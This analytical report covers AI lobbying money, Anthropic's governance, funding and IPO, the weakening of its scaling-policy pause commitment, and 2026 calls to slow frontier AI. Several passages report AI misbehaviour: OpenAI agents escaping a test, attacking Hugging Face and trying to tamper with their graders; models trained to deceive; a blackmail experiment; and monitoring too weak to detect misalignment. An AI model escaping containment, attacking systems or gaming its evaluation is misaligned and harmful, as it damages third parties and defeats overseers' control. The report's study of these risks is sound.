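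The November totals are less certain. They add up to $117 million, but The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, summarised by HR NEWS (2026), found only about $59 million of direct spending by late October. Late advertising, state races and the nonprofits' campaigns could account for much of the difference. In addition, the $63 million figure for Public First comes from the group itself.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

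Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Think Big attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration agency ICE. Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company because of its work for ICE.

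Think Big spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit, or $13.2 million, according to a tally of FEC records. Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35% with most of the votes counted.

Besides the help from Leading the Future, Lasher had the support of a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million on him. This brought spending by Bores's opponents to about $18 million, more than his supporters spent. Bloomberg, the governor and the retiring congressman also endorsed Lasher. The gap was about four points, so Think Big's $8 million could have decided the race, but so could any of Lasher's other advantages.

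The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him better known. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, reported that he had gained support since the attacks began, though nobody can say how he would have done without them.

Leading the Future also lost donors because of the campaign. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. He called the group a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

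### Wins the money caused and wins it joined

In November, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported these figures.

Most of the candidates in the first record were in safe seats, so their high win rate is weak evidence that the money helped. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that 40 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without any help and the other eight had a 40% chance. On average, about 41 would have won even if the money had no effect.

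Outside money has more influence in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis. Their spending probably did not decide some of the primaries their candidates won. Aaron Flint, a Republican whom Leading the Future backed in Montana, had Trump's endorsement and won his primary by 30 points, then lost in November.

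Public First is more likely to have changed a result in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary. It also backed Wiener, who will take over Pelosi's seat in Congress.

Leading the Future's most expensive defeat in November was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Other counts are slightly lower, probably because they cover different dates or committees. Graham's Democratic opponent campaigned partly on protecting children online, but Democrats gained nine Senate seats nationwide, so AI may have had little to do with the result.

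Winning candidates may not support the policies their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails. The donors may still have gained access to both, and some legislators may have quietly dropped AI bills to avoid becoming the next target. This deterrent effect would be important, but it can't be measured from election results.

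Donations to the president may have achieved more than the super PAC did. Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC in September 2025 (Schouten 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*), three months before the order against state AI laws. But Trump's AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, already opposed a patchwork of state laws, so Trump might well have issued the order without the donation.

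### Effects on the pace of development

There is little sign that any of these campaigns has changed how fast AI develops. SB 1047 would not have capped compute, and the large labs had already promised to test their models. The bill would have mattered more after something went wrong. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to notify California within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. If a court had found that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, the penalty could have reached 10% of the model's training compute cost, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

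Preemption would not have sped up frontier development much either, because the state laws it targets mostly require labs to disclose information. Opposition to data centres is a more serious obstacle. Local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Since a large site takes about two years to build, projects that fail now would reduce the supply of compute from about 2028, unless developers build elsewhere.

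Investors' money has not stopped this opposition and may have strengthened it slightly. The super PACs made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But many opponents of data centres worry about their electricity bills and would probably have objected anyway.

The donors could have more influence over future federal laws. A law allowing the government to delay a dangerous model would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future would need only 41 senators to stop it. The same rule makes it hard to pass a federal law preempting state limits on AI, so the group is better placed to block new federal limits than to remove the states' existing ones.

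## Anthropic: safety commitments under outside investment and a stock listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a lab that put safety first. In November 2026 it raised over $80 billion in the largest stock listing in history. The founders structured the company so that outside investors cannot outvote them. Even so, nine months before the listing Anthropic gave up its best-known safety commitment, a promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its precautions fell behind.

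### Why a safety lab builds frontier models

Anthropic's founders believed that to lead on safety, a lab had to build the most advanced models as well as produce theory and papers, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was training a version of its model, Claude, to deceive users so he could find out which methods would remove the deception. A model too weak to deceive anyone would be of little use for such work. The founders also expected a leading lab to have more influence over other companies' habits and new laws. If someone was going to build dangerous AI anyway, they preferred that a careful company build it first.

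Outsiders can do some of this research without owning a frontier model. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, included models from several other developers. Studying a model's internal workings or changing its training requires much fuller access, though labs could give it to independent researchers. The argument for a careful company also depends on its arrival not making other companies speed up. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, admitted that it added to the proliferation he feared.

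In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). That is a small share for a company that justifies being at the frontier partly by the safety research it can do there. But one week may not be typical, and 6% of such a large budget may still be more than most university groups could afford.

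The strategy is expensive because frontier models keep improving. A lab that stopped raising money in 2023 would not have had models like today's to study.

### From worried backers to cloud companies

Several of Anthropic's early investors were worried about AI risk. A company can choose sympathetic investors, but it has less control over who ends up with their shares. After Tallinn's round, Anthropic took money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a prominent effective altruist. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and its estate sold its stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

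Google and Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and also supply it with compute. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, alongside a larger investment from Nvidia, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May. The May investors included Blackstone, Brookfield, General Catalyst and the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part.

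Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares and the amount it owed on paper grew as its valuation rose. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*.

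Anthropic needs new money from investors mainly to pay for compute it has already agreed to buy, whereas OpenAI needs it to cover current losses.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. This status allows the directors to turn down profitable work on safety grounds, but doesn't require them to. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors weigh profit against these other considerations. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives California's attorney general a way to enforce the company's promises.

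The main protection specific to Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trust could elect rose over time. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

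The trust has five seats, one of them empty. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They have a lot of experience in public policy, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

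The seven founders hold separate power through a company they own, Founder LLC. Its one Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more stock cannot dilute that percentage. Each founder still in the LLC has one vote on how to use the share. If they cannot reach a majority, the LLC votes the share the way the ordinary shareholders voted.

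| Holder | Main power | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | Does not manage the company or set its strategy |
| Founder LLC | 50.1% of most votes, including those for the other directors | Lapses once fewer than three founders remain in it for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of most votes | Can decide a vote only if the founders are deadlocked |
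| Employees other than founders | Votes on a few special matters | Their special shares expire with the founders' share |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | No vote except where the law requires one | A buyer unconnected with Anthropic gets ordinary voting shares |

Public shareholders and partners therefore cannot force Anthropic to speed up by voting. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, they could not forbid the release. Nor could they dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade their elected directors to intervene, or replace them with others who would, which could take too long if the release was only days away. Staff and a large supplier could also pressure the directors, as happened with OpenAI's board in 2023.

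An empty seat also weakens the trust. Before the listing, the trust could elect four of seven directors but had filled only three seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Investors with preferred shares elected one director, and Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held the other two seats. If the six directors had split evenly, Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

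With the listing, venture investors lost the right to fill a board seat of their own. Under the new structure, the trust and the founders elect every director between them, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

It is harder to find out how the trust could lose its powers, because the exact terms are in a trust agreement that Anthropic has not published. Nothing in Anthropic's charter before the listing let shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required its consent. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion about a previous version of the charter. But the 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions that allowed a very large majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. In Mowshowitz's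 reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run the company.

Under Delaware's default rules, a company can also drop its public benefit status if the board and a majority of shareholder votes approve. Public shareholders could not force this change against the founders' wishes, and normally could not block it if the founders and the board wanted it.

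The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that shareholders have to trust the founders to do the right thing. That is true, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But the founders are shareholders too, each with about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $30 billion at the price in early December. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $6 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, although they may also want the price to rise so that they can give away more.

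Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, so they can't choose its directors, but they still have leverage because they can offer it worse terms when a contract comes up for renewal. Anthropic earned 47% of its 2025 revenue through their cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, and it needs their chips.

### How the promise to pause changed

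Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter tests before release. Anthropic had to check for dangerous abilities at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute.

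Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, whatever competitors were doing. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. But the commitment was never permanent, because the board could amend the policy after consulting the trust.

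Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In 2024 it added an exception, much like OpenAI's, for cases where rivals were less careful. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 with level-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Critics objected that Anthropic was changing a requirement just as it was about to apply.

The third version, from February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards for future models are now only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever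 it thinks this is right, which means little as a commitment because any company may do the same.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to disclose more. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks its models pose. Outsiders review some of these reports.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful lab could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped governments would turn such policies into law, but they mostly had not. It also thought any company would need a government's help to achieve the strictest security, which would have to withstand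 the best-resourced states.

These are serious reasons, and the one about testing is probably the best. A rule that requires a pause when a model is dangerous works poorly if nobody can tell whether the model is dangerous. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It did so partly to set an example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Making the promise depend on rivals has the same weakness as OpenAI's exception, because one careless lab can free the others from their commitments. The new condition is also hard to meet. Several labs have led at different times in 2026, so Anthropic could nearly always say in good faith that it was not clearly ahead.

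Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, told *Time* that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

No public document links the change to a request from investors. Anthropic had closed its $30 billion round less than two weeks earlier, but the timing alone does not show that investors caused the change. Investors probably contributed indirectly, as they did at OpenAI, by funding the competitors whose progress Anthropic gave as its reason. They had also made Anthropic a much larger business with more to lose from a pause. Anthropic's protections against investors did little here because its own leaders wanted the change.

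### Short-lived models and fixed bills

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The document lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warns its models could advance faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

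Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus because doing so protects them if shareholders later sue, so Anthropic's warnings are only weak evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The prospectus's account of how Anthropic makes money is more informative. More than 80% of its revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier" and warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains".

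When products have such short lives, even a brief delay can use up much of their best period. If a model has six months before a rival's model replaces it, a three-month delay takes away half of that time. The same delay would take away only 2.5% of the patent protection of a drug with ten years left.

Customers can also leave easily. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many large clients have no long-term contract, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Falling behind rivals may have slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 47%, after 144% in the second quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to rivals' models having become relatively better. He also mentions seasonal effects, and growth normally slows as a company gets larger.

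The 80% figure overstates how much Anthropic would lose by delaying a new model. When the company releases a new model, its existing customers switch to it, and revenue from the old model falls. Without the new model, many of them would keep using the old one. The loss depends on how many would go to a competitor instead, so it would be much smaller if all the leading labs delayed together.

Anthropic's suppliers expect payment at any speed. The largest agreements in the prospectus are:

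| Supplier or contract | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An equipment lease | about $125 billion | Five years |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | $111 billion | Several years |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller clouds | up to $86 billion | Into 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Several years |

Anthropic must pay for its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Its agreement with SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, will cost about $3.1 billion a month (about $37 billion a year) once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

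Published totals for Anthropic's capacity commitments differ. 24 Chasa, citing Reuters, gives at least $518 billion over ten years. Roughly $417 billion of that, about 80%, is under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for even if it does not use the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, probably because he includes more leases and recent agreements. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that the total had reached about $895 billion by early December.

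Fixed compute bills make it more expensive to delay a release. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, for a profit of about $1.9 billion. If a late release had sent a quarter of the revenue from new models, or $3.4 billion, to rivals, a fixed compute bill would have left Anthropic with a loss of $1.5 billion. Compute cost it about 55 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, so if it could have cut compute in proportion to the lost revenue, it would have saved $1.9 billion and still made a profit of about $0.3 billion.

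To meet these payments comfortably, Anthropic also needs its revenue to keep rising, and it expects new models to bring most of the increase. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion comes to about $90 billion a year, while revenue at the third quarter's rate is $68 billion a year. Payments will probably be higher than average in the early years, because the SpaceX contract and the equipment lease are among the shortest commitments.

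Anthropic's contracts reward speed, but the company could still pause. With the proceeds of the listing, it has roughly $250 billion, enough to absorb a loss of $1.5 billion a quarter for decades if its commitments stopped growing and most of its customers stayed. It could also use spare chips for safety research or, where contracts allow, rent them out while chips are scarce. Anthropic says it limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was skilled at hacking. That decision may have cost it revenue, and it has since delayed a large training run.

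Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from the prospectus. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls it a paradox that Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, when more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Anthropic's founding argument withstands this objection only if each new generation of models helps safety research more than it adds to the danger, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have measured whether it does.

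### METR's review of the risk report

The risk reports that Anthropic now publishes are only as useful as their evidence. On 20 October 2026, six days before the prospectus became public, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it trains models to behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

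This makes the low rating less reassuring for later models, because limited capability is a source of safety and Anthropic is spending tens of billions of dollars to make its models more capable. Frequent releases also make reviews go out of date sooner. By the time METR published its findings about July, Anthropic had already released a newer Opus model.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so investors who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view. Still, Anthropic gave a critic access to unflattering material and let it publish its conclusions just before the listing. The 2023 policy had no comparable requirement, and such a review may prove more useful than a promise to pause that depended on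 Anthropic's own tests.

### After the listing

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit status. Demand for the shares showed little sign of this. Institutions placed about $400 billion of orders and individuals about $100 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78.

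Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold, and the rest went to Anthropic, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares. With the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the total came to $119.5 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026).

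Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell by more than 10% on the second. By 4 December they had reached $126, about 52% above the offer price, and the company was worth around $1.66 trillion. Anthropic had by then reported a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, including a $5 billion charge for computing hardware it had bought at prices inflated by high demand.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is broader than anything in the current scaling policy, which lets Anthropic take its rivals' behaviour into account. It is only a statement by the chief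 executive, however, and sets no tests or thresholds. But a listed company can be sued for misleading investors, so Anthropic now has a legal reason to be careful about what it claims for its safety work.

Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of its employees' shares, which might lead some to leave. Employees could also press the company to put safety first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people who joined for its safety mission may lose trust in management if they think the company is falling short. Some large shareholders will not react to news of a delay or a safety shortfall, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to hold its shares regardless of its safety policy.

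## The 2026 calls to slow down and how investors responded

In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier labs slow down. Sam Altman agreed the same day, although OpenAI would soon ask investors for another $30 billion. Investors had valued both companies on the expectation of rapid growth, so these offers to slow down tested how they would react.

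### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei fears that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun researchers' ability to understand and control the models.

The other is the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the software grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds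 of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, and nobody has tested it.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could have learned little from them about preventing either. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, which is a good answer to people who ask what labs would do with the time. But Anthropic used only about 6% of its research compute for safety in the July week for which it disclosed a figure, so the benefit would depend on labs moving people and chips to safety work.

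The proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

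Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Agreeing to limit progress is harder, because competitors that jointly restrict what they produce may break American antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked in a footnote for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that labs could limit the compute they use for training, how they structure training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

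He would prefer a law that covers every American frontier lab, including those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wants labs to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei describes four levels of ambition for agreements with China, summarised in 24 Chasa. Governments could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models together before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, or slow or pause development more broadly. He thinks a broad pause is unlikely soon because countries could cheat. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, raises the same problem with the speed limit. Amodei compares that limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can easily tell whether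 its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Evaluators inside the labs could tell, but China would have to let them in.

### What the other leaders endorsed

Altman made the most specific promises. He agreed that pacing was needed and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. On 14 September he supported a single federal safety framework and said that slowing down did not mean stopping. He did not commit to a limit on how fast OpenAI would improve its models.

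The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reports that Altman also ruled out a stock listing in 2026, citing safety. Safety may not have been the only reason, since public investors could have objected to OpenAI's valuation, as private investors did when the company turned to them that autumn.

Elon Musk's whole response was "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to any policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases give no sign that Google slowed down, but they are consistent with Hassabis's support, because Amodei's plan allows new models and Google may have trained these before September.

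Microsoft published draft rules for its own future models on 14 September. The rules bar the models from forming their own goals or hiding misconduct, but do not limit how quickly Microsoft develops new ones. Microsoft plans to apply the rules to development from 2027. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting on AI safety later that month but did not sign the resulting accord.

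### The market on 14 September

The essay appeared on a Saturday. On the following Monday, the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 5.9%, its biggest daily fall since 1 July. Other shares moved in very different directions, according to 罗 (2026), in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能"踩刹车*:

| Company or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Corning, which makes optical fibre | down more than 13% |
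| Coherent, which makes optical components | down more than 12% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | down 5.9% |
| Nvidia | down 3.4% |
| S&P 500 | down 0.5% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software | up 4% to 7.4% |
| CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company | up almost 14% |

SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13.2% during the day in Tokyo.

Investors had other worries that Monday. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers*. Oil prices were also rising, and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) attributes the market's overall movement that day largely to oil.

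But the prospect of a slowdown in AI explains better than oil and interest rates why chip shares fell so far while software shares rose. A slowdown would mean fewer orders for chip makers and less competition for software companies, whose shares had been falling because investors feared that AI would take their business. So the calls to slow down probably caused much of the fall in chip shares.

One day's prices are much weaker evidence of how large a slowdown investors expected. A share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much it would reduce the company's value. If a real slowdown would cut the value of chip companies by 60%, a 5.9% fall would mean that investors thought it about 10 percentage points more likely than before. If it would cut their value by only 20%, the same fall would mean an increase of about 30 points. The prices also don't show whether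 investors believe AI is dangerous, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would still sell chip shares if they expected labs to buy fewer chips.

Even after the fall, the index was up 57% for the year. According to Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026), in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*, it had already lost 14% since June, before Amodei's essay, as investors questioned whether profits would justify the cost of AI infrastructure. Later falls in AI valuations had other causes as well. Alphabet's shares fell sharply in October over its spending and weak growth in search advertising. In November, OpenAI accepted a lower valuation than it had sought, and its investors' reported complaints were about its finances. Higher interest rates also hurt companies that borrow to build data centres.

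### Analysts who expected spending to continue

Several analysts thought the fall would be brief. Dennis Dick of Triple D Trading called it "more of a hiccup", according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts still expected strong demand for AI capacity over several years, and that Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears "overblown".

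Billy Leung of Global X Management made the best case for this view. He told Bloomberg that pacing would not really change what companies spend on chips and power. If customers kept adopting AI while new capabilities arrived more slowly, companies would have more time to earn money from what they had already built.

Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote was less confident. She asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if revenue grew more slowly than expected.

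Whether Leung or Ozkardeskaya is right depends partly on who slows down. If every leading lab delayed its next model, most customers would probably keep paying for current ones, as Leung expects. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers and still owe its suppliers. Even a joint slowdown could cause the problem Ozkardeskaya describes, because labs have signed contracts for far more compute than they can comfortably pay for with their present revenue.

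Anthropic's listing in November is better evidence than the September fall of how investors regard a lab that talks about slowing down. Investors ordered about $500 billion of shares even though Amodei had been calling for slower progress for two months, so a lab can call for pacing and still raise a great deal of money. But investors may have bought because they did not expect any slowdown to cost much, in which case the listing is weak evidence of how they would react to an expensive one.

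### Sacks's objection and the antitrust problem

David Sacks replied that labs that want to slow down can do so themselves, without special treatment from the government. This is true of much of what Amodei wants. Any lab can let evaluators in, spend more on safety or delay a model without asking its competitors.

It is less convincing about the speed of the whole industry. A lab that delays by itself gives its rivals time to take its customers and staff, and the risk falls only a little if the rivals carry on at the same speed. An agreement among labs to slow down would reduce each lab's loss, but it may be illegal.

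Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements, but they treat some kinds, including price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal without looking at their effects. Holland & Knight thinks a court could put a pacing agreement in this category, and a safety justification would then probably not make it legal. Labs would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each decided its own timetable, though existing law only partly protects joint research.

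On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

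The consumers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew coordination was legally risky. Altman had said on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Working together on safety differs from agreeing to slow down, so the consumers may well lose. But a lab's lawyers now have good reason to advise against discussing timetables with competitors.

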